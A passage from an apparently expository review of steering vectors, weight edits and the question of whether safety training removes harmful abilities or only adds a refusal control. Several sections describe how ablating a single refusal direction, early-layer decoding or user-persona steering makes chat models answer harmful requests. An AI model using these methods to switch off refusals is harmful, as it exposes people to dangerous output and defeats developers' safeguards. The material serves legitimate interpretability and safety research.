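If the two input directions are (1, 0) with gain 2 and (0, 1) with gain 1, and the average input is (3, −1), the recipe gives $u$ = (2, −1). The average input then scores 7. The guarantee covers only the average input, so the edit can push an unusual input away from the trait, as it does with (−1, 1), which scores −3.

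The researchers scale the edit to have the same Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) as the original matrix, so the strength $\alpha$ is comparable across layers. By default, they edit the attention output matrices, which write to the residual stream.

They tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with a benchmark from earlier work on persona vectors, which are activation directions for character traits. A language model scored the replies for each trait, up to 100. For every method the researchers chose the setting with the highest trait score that still kept the text reasonably coherent. One of the rival methods was the earlier *Steer2Edit* by Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), which also turns steering vectors into weight edits but concentrates on the components most aligned with the vector. These are the results for "evil" on Llama, with scores on MMLU,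 a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Method | "Evil" score, amplified | MMLU | GSM8K | "Evil" score, suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 68.3 | 77.1 | 95 |
| Activation steering | 14 | 67.3 | 75.8 | 59 |
| Steer2Edit | 27 | 63.5 | 74.9 | 0.1 |
| Training-free task vector | 63 | 68.3 | 76.4 | 0.5 |
| Contrastive weight steering | 91 | 67.8 | 74.5 | 2 |
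| Task vector from fine-tuning | 96 | 65.2 | 60.0 | 9 |

The new edit amplified the trait far more than activation steering did and left general knowledge almost unchanged. Fine-tuned task vectors amplified it even more but greatly reduced mathematical performance. On Qwen, though, the new edit and activation steering both raised sycophancy to about 90.

For the last column, the researchers instructed the model to be evil and then applied each edit with its sign reversed. The training-free edit lowered the evil score from 95 to 0.5, the hallucination score from 98 to 2, and the sycophancy score from 92 to 15. Activation steering lowered the hallucination score only to 79 and the sycophancy score to 54. The comparison is somewhat unfair to activation steering, because the researchers reused the strengths they had chosen for amplification and did not tune any method for suppression.

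These edits also affect traits they weren't built to change. On Llama, the edit against hallucination alone cut the evil score from 95 to 26 and the sycophancy score from 92 to 51. On Qwen, it cut the evil score from 70 to 0.02, which is lower than the score after the edit against evil. The three traits may share something inside the model, or the edit may work partly by making the model less likely to follow the instruction to misbehave.

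The edits had much smaller effects on tests unrelated to the benchmark. Adding the evil edit lowered Llama's accuracy on questions of moral judgement from 50 to 46 per cent, and subtracting it raised accuracy to 55 per cent. Eleven of twelve scores on these tests moved in the expected direction, mostly by a few points.

Perin and colleagues compared an edit built from a steering vector with the steering vector itself, at the same layer and over a range of strengths. They applied the steering vector both after the attention part and after the whole layer, and the edit still gave a better trade-off between trait and general knowledge. This is probably because $u\cdot x$ varies, so the edit pushes some tokens harder than others. Perin and colleagues suggest that the advantage comes from encoding the push in the weights, but that can't be the full explanation, because a constant stored in a bias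 is also in the weights and would behave exactly like ordinary steering.

### From a weight change back to a steering vector

The conversion also works in the other direction. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, start from a fine-tuned weight change $\tau$ and ask how the activations respond when the model moves a tiny step along it. For a given prompt, let $h(\lambda)$ be the activation at some layer when the weights are $\theta_0 + \lambda\tau$. For small $\lambda$,

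$$h(\lambda) \approx h(0) + \lambda\,h'(0),$$

where $h'(0)$ is the rate at which the activation starts to move. Averaging $h'(0)$ over many prompts gives a single steering vector.

This approximation has two sources of error. One is curvature: the activation sets off along a straight line but may bend away from it as the weights move further. Kunda and colleagues show that this error is at most

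$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,C\lambda^2,$$

where $C$ measures the sharpest bending along the way, so doubling the strength quadruples the bound. If one number in the activation follows $h(\lambda) = 1 + 3\lambda + 2\lambda^2$, for example, the straight line is off by 0.02 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and by 2 at $\lambda = 1$. The other error comes from using one average vector for all prompts. It is small if the prompts' activations are close together, or if the push hardly changes from one to another.

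The researchers fine-tuned three small models to use laboured analogies, bullet points or archaic, overblown language. They compared the resulting vectors with five existing methods, steering at one layer and testing the styles singly and in combination. A classifier found the requested style 42.6 per cent of the time with first-order vectors, 27.4 per cent with difference in means and 30.3 per cent with the best existing method. A modified way of combining the weight changes, designed to reduce the bending, raised the figure for first-order vectors to 46.4 per cent. But most of the advantage came from one model, and on Gemma 4 E2B the gain over the best alternative was less than one percentage point.

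Using the weight changes directly, without converting them to vectors, produced the requested style 78.2 per cent of the time. The vectors did worse partly because a fixed vector cannot express everything the weight changes can, and partly because the vectors acted at only one layer while the weight changes acted at every layer. The success rate for analogies fell the most, from 74 to 20 per cent, perhaps because building an answer around an analogy takes more than a constant shift in tone.

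### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small model

GPT-6 Astra built the looping direction from made-up passages as part of a widely discussed experiment in November 2026, which showed how easily people can mistake one kind of steering for another. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without gradient training. Astra changed 0.016 per cent of the weights, and Qwen's score on 500 competition problems rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. The researchers presented this as a new ability of language models to read and write weights directly.

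Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, wrote the edit out. Before it, 93 per cent of Qwen's answers had run out of space without finishing. Astra scaled its looping direction, a difference in means, to length one and used it as $s$. It then edited the last matrix of the feed-forward part in two layers. That matrix adds up columns $w_j$, each multiplied by the activity of one neuron, and Astra replaced some of them with

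$$w_j - \alpha\,(s\cdot w_j)\,s.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is ablation, because the column no longer writes anything along the looping direction. Astra settled on $\alpha = 6$ for the 64 columns per layer that wrote most along $s$ on looping text. A column that had pushed the model towards looping by 1 unit then pushed it away by 5.

The edit changes each chosen column by a multiple of $s$, so it is a rank-one edit, with $u_j = -\alpha\,(s\cdot w_j)$ for the chosen columns and zero for the rest. ZhiW and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, therefore described it as activation steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. They improved on it by keeping the direction and training $u$, which they call the sensing vector.

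The direction mattered more than the exact choice of weights. On Astra's practice problems, ablating the looping direction in both layers raised accuracy from about 9 to 33 per cent, while ablating a random direction in the same way raised it to 12.5 per cent. Barry kept Astra's direction but used a standard optimisation method to choose which columns to change and by how much. This version changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's edit and scored 51.7 per cent on the 500 problems, against 50.9 per cent for Astra's edit in the same re-run.

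The edit did not add to Qwen's mathematical ability. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) points out that the unedited model already scores 44 to 52 per cent in its default setting, with long-form "thinking" mode off. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the score only from 6.8 to at most 7.7 per cent.

### What "where" can mean

Takehi and colleagues describe the fix as a change to the weights, and ZhiW describes it as a change to the activations. Both versions give the same numbers at every token, so neither seems to be the one true location of the change.

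Even a weight edit can work in layers other than those where the behaviour arises. Astra edited layers 15 and 19, while Syed's edits to the same Qwen model were mostly in the first three layers, and both reduced the looping. Combining Astra's edit with one of Syed's at half strength scored 62.2 per cent, compared with 52.1 per cent for Astra's alone, so the two edits were not simply making the same repair in different places. Neither result shows which layers caused the looping.

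Steering makes it harder to distinguish retained behaviour from removed behaviour. Relearning a removed behaviour requires changing the weights, but any fixed steering vector can also be stored as a small change to the weights. When steering restores a behaviour, it could therefore be described as either bringing out what was there or teaching the model a little of what was missing. Which description fits better depends on how much the steering vector supplies and how much the rest of the network already does. With Qwen's mathematics, anyone could switch off the thinking mode and see that the unedited model could already solve the problems, but safety training rarely leaves a switch that allows such an independent check.

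## The case that safety training leaves behaviour in place and adds a control over it

The evidence that harmful behaviour survives safety training is indirect. The argument usually starts from the purpose of the training. A model that can write a good marketing email can write most of a phishing email, and developers want to keep that ability because nearly everyone who uses it has a harmless purpose. They therefore have little reason to remove the skill through safety training, and only need to change which requests the model answers.

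On this view, a network acquires its knowledge and skills while learning to predict trillions of tokens, and the much shorter training that follows mostly teaches it when to use them. The smallest change that would make the model refuse harmful requests is to add a control, a part of the network that responds to such requests by triggering a refusal. Switching off the control should then let the model answer harmful requests about as competently as any others. If training had removed the skill instead, the model would stop refusing but write nonsense.

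### One direction in 13 chat models

Most of the later work builds on an experiment by Arditi and colleagues. They compared the activations of 13 open chat models, from five families and with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They recorded each model's activations after the end of the request, just before the reply begins. This gave a difference-in-means vector for every layer and token position, and they used another 32 requests of each kind to choose the vector that controlled refusal best. They left out the last fifth of the layers because a direction found there might control only the opening word of a refusal.

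They then tested the chosen direction on 100 new harmful requests and 100 new harmless ones. Without steering, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and hardly any of the harmless ones. Adding the vector at one layer made them refuse harmless requests, and ablating the direction at every layer largely ended refusal. In Llama 3 8B, ablation cut the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase from 95 to 1 per cent. The share that a safety classifier rated as safe fell from 97 to 15 per cent, so the model was giving unsafe replies and not just omitting the stock phrases.

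As the view predicts, general abilities barely changed. Scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell by less than one point on average. The largest drop was Qwen 7B's, from 48.1 to 41.8 per cent on school mathematics.

Scores on TruthfulQA, however, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions, fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. The direction may therefore also help a model challenge false premises in ordinary questions. If so, the control is not entirely separate from the abilities it is supposed to leave unchanged.

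Developers often place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's first message. Llama 2's default system prompt includes an instruction to avoid harmful, unethical and illegal content. With the direction ablated and no system prompt, the three Llama 2 models gave harmful answers to between 61 and 80 per cent of 159 requests. Adding the system prompt reduced this to 23 per cent for the smallest model, 7 per cent for the middle one and 4 per cent for the largest. Qwen's default system prompt only describes the model as a helpful assistant, and including it made little difference.

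Arditi and colleagues suspect that the models followed the instruction to avoid harm because ablation left their ability to follow instructions intact. To follow that instruction, a model must still be able to tell which requests are harmful, which fits later evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Ablation seems to have removed the models' tendency to refuse unprompted, but they could still recognise harm and decline, as one would expect if the direction were a control. Llama 2 could still refuse without the direction when told to be careful, which also limits the claim that refusal needs it.

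The researchers describe their result as an existence proof. They showed that such a direction exists in these 13 models, but they did not claim to have found the best way to extract it or to know whether larger proprietary models have one.

### Refusal in base models

If safety training only adds a control, it may not have to build all of that control from scratch. Arditi and colleagues compared four chat models with their base models. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles, to measure how closely each model's activations aligned with the chat model's refusal direction. In both the base and chat models, similarity was high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning repurposes a representation the base model already has.

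Base models also refuse some harmful requests. In 2024 tests, the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48 per cent of 100 harmful requests on average, compared with 90 per cent for their chat versions. The prompts were laid out as conversations between a user and an assistant, and a base model predicts how such a text would continue. Assistants in the training data often decline to help with crimes, so a refusal is a plausible continuation.

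Adding a refusal direction raised the base models' refusals to more than 88 per cent of the harmful requests, whether the direction came from the chat model or the base model. In Qwen and Gemma, ablating the direction nearly ended the base model's refusals. In those two models, at least, chat training appears to have strengthened a mechanism that was already working.

LLaMA 1 was the exception. It refused about half the requests, but often by replying that it did not understand them or did not know how to help. Ablating the refusal direction did not stop these refusals, although adding a direction could still produce more of them. Its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations, and ablation worked on it only with a direction taken from Vicuna itself.

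That exception matters because the other two base models may refuse like chatbots only because their training data contained many chatbot refusals. Developers no longer train base models purely on text that people wrote for the web. Qwen's developers have used earlier Qwen models to produce training text for later ones and have mixed in examples of instructions and answers, while Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's training data. ChatGPT transcripts had also spread across the web by the time both models were trained.

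LLaMA 1's web data predate ChatGPT, so it can't have learned to refuse from ChatGPT transcripts. Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a documented public collection of text, also refused, though only 13 per cent of the time. So some refusal comes from ordinary text. But the stronger finding, that base and chat models refuse through the same direction, comes from the two models that may have seen assistant text.

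In a later experiment, *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six versions of a model that saw different data late in pre-training. After a first round of fine-tuning on example answers, all six refused at similar rates. Their refusal rates diverged after a second round, which used the same recipe for each, and the version given safety-related text refused harmful requests most consistently. So two base models can look alike and still respond differently to the same safety training, depending on the data they saw late in pre-training.

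### What changes between the base model and the chat model

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) gives the most direct comparison of what fine-tuning preserves and changes. To study factual knowledge, the researchers ran the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B on true statements and matching false ones. They swapped activations between the paired statements, one layer and token at a time, and recorded which swaps changed the model's judgement. The resulting maps for the two models were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.98. Activations from the base model also nearly always worked when inserted into the chat model. Activations from the chat model often failed in the base model, which suggests that fine-tuning had added new representations of facts while keeping the old ones usable.

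The direction that separates true from false statements also survived. Steering the chat model with the base model's truth direction worked about as well as steering it with its own.

Refusal did not follow this pattern. The researchers took refusal directions from the base model, from a partly trained version that had only been fine-tuned on example answers, and from the finished chat model. They tried all three in the chat model, with 100 requests of each kind:

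| Direction used in the chat model | Harmful requests refused, direction ablated | Harmless requests refused, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| From the base model | 95% | 8% |
| From the partly trained model | 36% | 98% |
| From the chat model itself | 1% | 100% |

The base model's direction did almost nothing. The researchers found the same pattern in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the two models whose chat direction had worked in the base version. Directions seem to transfer only from the chat model to the base model.

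This is a mixed result for the view. Knowledge stays where it was, as expected if safety training leaves abilities alone. But the refusal control is partly new, so fine-tuning does not merely strengthen a mechanism that was already complete. The view can still hold, because it requires only the harmful behaviour, and not the control over it, to predate safety training.

*SafeEvo* (2026) pursues the stronger idea that the control exists before safety training. In models that have not yet had this training, it searches for a small set of weights that produces refusals on its own, while the remaining weights produce compliance. It then fine-tunes only that set.

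### Learning when to use an ability

Reasoning models offer a parallel case. They write out long chains of steps and often backtrack, reconsidering an earlier step. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) computed a steering vector for backtracking from the base model's activations. Adding this vector to the reasoning model made it backtrack about as reliably as a vector computed from the reasoning model itself, but neither vector made the base model backtrack.

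So the representation existed before the reasoning training, which trained the network to use it. This supports the idea that fine-tuning reuses existing representations. It also shows that a representation can be present without the behaviour, because the base model lacked whatever turns that representation into a change of course.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues that reasoning training mainly teaches a model when to use skills the base model already has, and tests this by building a hybrid. The base model writes the text, a classifier taken from the reasoning model detects when a particular kind of reasoning step is due, and a steering vector then pushes the base model to take that step. If the hybrid performs like the reasoning model, training must mainly have taught timing. That conclusion depends on how much reasoning ability the vectors themselves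 can add, because the researchers trained them to reproduce the reasoning model's next tokens.

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) applies the same idea to restrictions on what a model will say. It argues that detecting a sensitive topic and deciding how to respond are separate processes, connected by routing that each model learns in training. The evidence comes from political censorship in Chinese models. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) reports figures from a companion study of four models. Probes identified politically sensitive questions with 94 to 99 per cent accuracy in all four, so the models represented the topic about equally well, but their responses differed. Qwen2.5-7B answered with propaganda 94 per cent of the time, while GLM-4-9B answered accurately 88 per cent of the time.

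Frank then looked for the routing in both censorship and the refusal of harmful requests. In Qwen3-8B, the signal for a sensitive request forms before the middle of the network. An attention head in the next layer reads the sensitive word and triggers later heads, which strengthen the push towards refusal. Disabling the trigger head weakened five of the six later heads that Frank tested in Qwen, three of five in Phi-4-mini and two of three in Gemma 2 2B.

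A control added on top of existing abilities would need roughly this mechanism. But disabling the trigger did not change what the model wrote, so if there is a control, it has more than one part. In an initial test on 30 requests, Phi-4-mini refused all 30 with or without its trigger head, and it still refused 18 after Frank intervened on 26 heads across several layers.

### Answers in the earlier layers

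If the model turns to refusal only in its later layers, the earlier layers might still be forming an answer. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B in *Who's asking?* (2024). They rewrote a standard set of harmful requests to sound less blatant and kept 100 for testing. The chat model answered, or at least showed willingness to answer, 39 per cent of these. The researchers then produced the first token of each reply by sending the activation from an earlier layer to the final step, skipping the layers in between, and let the model continue normally from there.

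This early decoding produced answers to 56 per cent of the requests across the layers after the thirteenth. The paper concludes that safety training does not remove harmful abilities from the whole network, and that earlier layers often still contain harmful information when the final text is safe.

The 56 per cent figure is generous, because a request counted as answered if decoding from *any* of those layers produced an answer. The best single layer reached only 40 per cent, about the same as the unmodified model. A reply that merely indicated willingness also counted as an answer, and human raters agreed only moderately about which replies met that standard. The better-supported finding is that skipping different layers led the model to answer different requests. Ghandeharioun and colleagues infer from this that the safeguards are spread over the layers.

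The researchers' other experiment is stronger evidence that the ability to answer remains. They built vectors for the kind of person the model takes the user to be, and steered with them at a single layer. Subtracting the vector for a selfish user raised the share of requests answered from 39 to about 52 per cent. Steering with a vector built from statements about refusing had a much smaller effect. When the researchers had the model describe its steered activations, it attributed more innocent motives to the user. A model that answers one kind of user and refuses another evidently has the ability to answer. But steering may have worked by changing how the model interpreted the request, not by changing a control over refusal.

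### Beliefs about minds

The view should also apply to things other than crime that safety training suppresses. For example, developers often train chat models not to claim that they are conscious. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, asked whether this training affects how models attribute minds to other things. They gave questionnaires to the chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, asking, for example, how far a cheetah experiences emotions or the ocean is conscious.

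They ran each model in three conditions: unmodified, with the refusal direction ablated, and with a consciousness vector added. The vector was a difference in means between texts that affirm and texts that deny being conscious. These are the average ratings from 0 to 10, along with those of 500 people in the United States where the researchers collected them:

| Mind attributed to | Unmodified | Refusal direction ablated | Consciousness vector added | People |
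|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.2 | 4.8 | 7.0 | – |
| Chatbots | 2.4 | 4.4 | 7.0 | 2.6 |
| Technology | 1.9 | 3.7 | 6.8 | 1.9 |
| Natural things such as the ocean | 2.3 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 2.4 |
| Animals | 4.0 | 5.6 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| Humans | 7.0 | 7.6 | 7.1 | – |

Belief in God and in supernatural things such as ghosts also rose. The models did no worse at theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and intend. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) had already reported much the same pattern from ablation alone, whether or not the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

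The researchers interpret these results as safety training suppressing a broad tendency to see minds, which steering then restores. The best evidence for this is the breadth of the effect. They chose the strength of the consciousness vector to increase the models' claims about their own consciousness, not to change ratings of cows or belief in ghosts.

The word "restores" is harder to justify, because the unmodified models already rated chatbots, technology and nature much as people do, and both interventions moved those ratings away from the human averages. Ablation brought the ratings closer only for animals. But on a separate set of 95 survey questions about values, religion and feelings, both interventions brought the models' answers closer to people's.

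The averages also hide large differences between models. Ablating the refusal direction raised the model's rating of its own consciousness from 1.9 to 7.6 in Gemma 2 2B, but only from 0.00 to 0.15 in Gemma 2 9B. Adding the consciousness vector raised the 9B model's rating to 6.0. The refusal direction was therefore not the main thing keeping that model's rating at zero.

A more basic difficulty is that the study uses ablation to stand in for a model without safety training, which assumes that removing a direction undoes the training. Comparing the steered models' answers with a base model's would help test that assumption. Kim and colleagues compared base and chat versions only for Llama 3 8B, and they compared the versions' directions, not their answers. During fine-tuning, the angle between the direction for refusing and the direction for attributing minds widened from 100 to 110 degrees,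 while the angle between refusing and theory of mind stayed at 86. So fine-tuning changed how the model relates minds to refusal, as the researchers expected. It is still unknown whether the steered models have the same beliefs as the base model.

### Newer models and other architectures

Arditi and colleagues' central finding has held up in several settings since 2024. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) followed OLMo, a model whose developers release intermediate versions, from base model to finished assistant. After the first stage of fine-tuning, which used example answers, the model had a working refusal direction. The direction stayed nearly the same through later stages, but ablating it had a substantially larger effect in the later versions. The stages differed in both data and method, so the comparison can't show which caused the larger effect.

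The refusal direction depends on how a model is trained. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) applied three training methods to Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those produced by the other two methods. Different training methods may therefore build different controls over the same abilities.

The finding also extends beyond models that write from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with a reply of blanks and fills them in over several rounds. Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that a single direction controls refusal in two versions of LLaDA, a model of this type. The direction worked across English and Chinese. They could even find it at tokens before the user's request, because every token in such a model can draw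 on the whole prompt. A third model, MMaDA, refused less to begin with and showed no such clear pattern. The direction from LLaDA did not transfer reliably to Llama 3 8B, so although refusal can be steered this way in both architectures, they do not share a single direction.

The evidence is thinner for the largest models. Frank screened nine more models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and found candidate trigger heads in each, but did not test whether later heads depended on them. In all four pairs of models that Frank compared, intervening on the strongest single head had a smaller effect in the larger model.

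### The argument in premises

The inference from these experiments to the claim that harmful behaviour is retained can be written as follows:

1. Before safety training, the network had the machinery for producing harmful answers.
2. After safety training, the model refuses to give those answers by default.
3. When researchers ablate one direction, the model gives them, and its general abilities hardly change.
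4. *(Assumed, not shown by the experiments.)* The steered model produces the answers with the machinery that the network had before safety training.
5. Therefore that machinery survived safety training, and the harmful behaviour was retained.

The base models answered about half of the harmful requests, which supports premise 1, and Arditi and colleagues' tests support premises 2 and 3. Premise 4, however, concerns how the steered model arrives at its answer, and the experiments mostly record the answer itself. A steered model and a base model could arrive at similar answers in different ways.

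There is still good reason to believe premise 4. Ablation only removes a direction from the activations, which can hardly supply the knowledge for a detailed answer, so that knowledge must already have been in the network. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* supports this by finding that facts stay where they were after post-training. The reasoning is weaker for the consciousness vector, because it is added to the activations and could itself produce part of the behaviour.

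The difficulty with this case is that answering a harmful request takes more than knowledge. Given a question, a base model may well continue with another question. A chat model learns to give clear and complete answers in the same period of training in which it learns to refuse, so at least some of what a steered chat model uses to answer was learned after base training. The claim that the *knowledge* survived safety training has better support, but it is weaker, since a network can keep the facts needed for a harmful answer without keeping the behaviour of giving it.

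## The case that steering shows control and not representation

The argument for retained behaviour assumes that a steered model produces harmful answers using the mechanisms it had before safety training. Sceptics reply that steering gives no reason to believe this. A tap below the kneecap makes the leg kick, but it doesn't show that the tendon represents kicking or that a person uses the same pathway to kick a football. Similarly, on the sceptical view, a network's response to a steering vector may have little to do with how the network works without steering.

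A model's later layers turn any activations they receive into a probability for every token, including activations that no text would produce. Some of these activations lead to polite emails and others to harmful answers. A researcher who finds that adding a vector makes the model polite has therefore learned how the later layers respond to that addition. To show that the model *represents* politeness along that vector, she would also have to show that its activations move along the vector in ordinary use, and that this movement causes the model to write politely.

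The sceptical view does not imply that safety training removed the harmful behaviour, only that pushing can't tell us whether it did.

### Many vectors with one effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath make part of this argument algebraically. Suppose an activation has three numbers and the later layers ignore the third. Adding (1, 0, 0) then has exactly the same effect as adding (1, 0, 5), even though the two vectors are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 1/√26, or about 0.2. A researcher who sees only the model's output can't tell whether someone added (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 5) or even (1, 0, −300). A steering vector is *identifiable* if no other vector would produce the same observed effects, so none of these three is identifiable.

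In a real model, a small push $\alpha v$ changes the scores for the next token by roughly $\alpha J v$. The matrix $J$ holds the rate at which each score changes with each number in the activation. If some vector $v_0$ has no effect, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, it can ride along with any steering vector:

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv.$$

The vectors that $J$ sends to zero form its null space. Because $J$ differs from prompt to prompt, a wider range of prompts might expose some of the components in this space. But more prompts don't help if the same directions have no effect on any of them.

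A vocabulary has far more tokens than an activation has numbers, so the shape of $J$ does not force it to have a null space. How much of the activation has no effect therefore has to be measured. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that most directions have almost no effect in practice. They recorded activations for 200 prompts and found that these varied appreciably along about 60 of 4,096 directions in Llama 3.1 8B, and along between 116 and 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5 3B.

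This is weaker evidence than it looks. Pushing activations along a direction could have a large effect even if they rarely vary along it, and the paper acknowledges that it includes no direct check of whether the two kinds of unused direction coincide. Also, 200 activations cannot vary along more than 199 directions, so the method would have classed at least 95 per cent of Llama's dimensions as unused whatever the model was like.

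### Did the vectors do anything?

In their main experiments, Venkatesh and Kurapath built difference-in-means vectors for five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They made each vector from 50 pairs of prompts and added it halfway through the two models, Llama and Qwen. They then compared replies to 100 test prompts with and without an added random perpendicular vector, using classifiers to score each trait. They report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and treat anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

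The cosine similarity between the difference-in-means vectors and vectors from principal component analysis ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet replies steered with the two kinds of vector scored similarly on every trait (d < 0.27). The paper's most striking case is sentiment in Llama, where the two vectors pointed in opposing directions (−0.54) but the replies scored almost the same (d = 0.19).

If adding one vector makes the replies more positive, adding a vector that points largely the other way should make them less positive. A simple explanation for the similar scores in that case is that neither vector changed sentiment much. The paper states that steering reliably worked and plots trait scores at strengths from 0 to 3, but its tables of trait effects compare steered replies only with other steered replies. A d of 0.12 between two vectors is impressive only if each vector has a large effect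 compared with no steering, such as a d of 2 rather than 0.1.

Other results in the paper fit the theory less well. With 50 random perpendicular vectors, the average d was as high as 0.29 for sentiment in Qwen. In a test across different topics and genres, it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the familiar prompts. The paper attributes this to greater variance in the classifiers' scores for those traits, but d is already scaled by the spread of the scores, so greater variance should make it smaller.

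The most informative test skips the classifiers and looks at the next-token scores themselves. Here the perpendicular vector had the same length as the steering vector. The table shows how far the steering vector moved the scores, and how much further they moved when the perpendicular vector came on top:

| Trait | Qwen: steering vector | Qwen: perpendicular vector on top | Llama: steering vector | Llama: perpendicular vector on top |
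|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 44 | 41 | 119 | 64 |
| Sentiment | 68 | 63 | 88 | 62 |
| Truthfulness | 113 | 118 | 206 | 121 |
| Politeness | 53 | 53 | 117 | 99 |
| Agreeableness | 76 | 65 | 120 | 85 |

In Qwen, the perpendicular vector moved the scores about as far as the steering vector did. The columns for the perpendicular vector would be close to zero if the later layers ignored the added part.

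Venkatesh and Kurapath rely instead on the finding that adding the perpendicular vector moved the scores only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as replacing the steering vector with a random one. But a replacement removes the effect of one vector and adds the effect of another. If the two effects are equal in size and at right angles to each other, then by Pythagoras the replacement moves the scores √2 times as far as adding a single vector. The ratio would then be 0.71 even without a null space. Qwen's five ratios are close to this, between 0.67 and 0.73.

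Another explanation in the paper for why the traits barely changed is that the perpendicular vector's effects are scattered across the vocabulary, while the steering vector's effects all push in the same direction. This may well be right, but it would mean that the steering vector affects the trait in a way that a random vector of the same length doesn't, which is a reason to take the steering vector more seriously.

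### What an ignored component leaves open

Even if a steering vector worked exactly as well after someone added components that have no effect on the model, that would not be evidence against the original direction. For example, if the third component has no effect, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) work equally well because they share the same first component.

The algebra shows that cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether two vectors have the same effect. For instance, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* found different refusal directions after different kinds of training, but these could differ mainly in components that later layers hardly use.

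Ablation can sometimes separate vectors that have the same effect when added. For example, if the activation is (2, 1, 0), ablating the direction (1, 0, 0) leaves (0, 1, 0), so the later layers lose the first number. Ablating the direction of (1, 0, 5) leaves about (1.9, 1, −0.4), which changes almost nothing for the later layers. This difference disappears if the third number rises and falls in step with the first. From (2, 1, 10), ablating (1, 0, 5) removes both numbers and leaves (0, 1, 0).

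Arditi and colleagues' result on refusal doesn't depend on addition alone, because they also ablated the direction. An arbitrary extra component in that direction, separate from refusal itself, would have disrupted the ablation. But one that ordinarily accompanies harmful requests could have gone undetected in both tests, and averaging over examples is likely to pick up such components.

### One vector with many effects

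In two experiments from November 2026, Hewitt challenged the assumption that a direction has a single meaning. In the first, he used gradient descent to train one vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. At one strength, the model writes replies with negative sentiment. Changing the vector's length to one of the other three strengths switches the task instead of making the replies more or less negative.

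In the second experiment, he trained two vectors that each steer the model toward a different task. Their sum steers it toward a third task, unrelated to either. This contradicts the other half of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts combine by adding their vectors.

It may seem odd that a network could respond this way, but a few neurons are enough. Let $z$ be the distance an activation lies along a direction, and combine three neurons that switch on at different thresholds:

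$$f(z) = \max(0, z-1) - 2\max(0, z-2) + \max(0, z-3).$$

This is zero up to $z = 1$, rises to 1 at $z = 2$, and is zero again from $z = 3$ on. Three more neurons with thresholds at 4, 5 and 6 respond only between 4 and 6. If the first group triggers one behaviour and the second group another, a push of 2 produces the first behaviour and a push of 5 produces the second. A large network has thousands of neurons in every layer, and gradient descent can search for a vector that exploits their thresholds.

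One could reply that Hewitt's vectors are unnatural. He trained them to have several effects, and they may rely on quirks that ordinary text never triggers. A difference in means is computed from the model's own activations, so perhaps it is less likely to rely on such quirks.

Hewitt sees no reason to call averages or sparse autoencoder features more natural than trained vectors. An average of activations in thousands of dimensions is a strange object, and nobody has settled what should count as a basic feature. He also points out that trained vectors perform better. He accepts that critics may be able to define naturalness precisely in a way that rules out his counterexamples, and he invites them to try.

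The point about better steering doesn't help him much, because if control over a model is no evidence of what the model represents, then better control is no evidence that a vector is natural. The rest of his answer is harder to dismiss. The reply depends heavily on the word "natural", and people who rely on that word should be able to say what it means.

Hewitt's experiments are existence proofs, and he grants that some directions may be truly linear in some contexts. The experiments show that researchers can't assume the refusal direction has only one meaning, or that its effect at one strength predicts its effect at another, though they don't show that it has four meanings. If steering at a strength of 5 restores a behaviour, a researcher who claims the model was already doing a little of it at strength 1 has to measure that separately.

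In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla compared steering vectors with a model's features more directly. If a steering vector encodes a concept, breaking it down into sparse autoencoder features should reveal the feature for that concept. Shukla tested 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, using four ways of making vectors at each of five layers. The right feature appeared among the top 20 at most 0.4 per cent of the time, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance.

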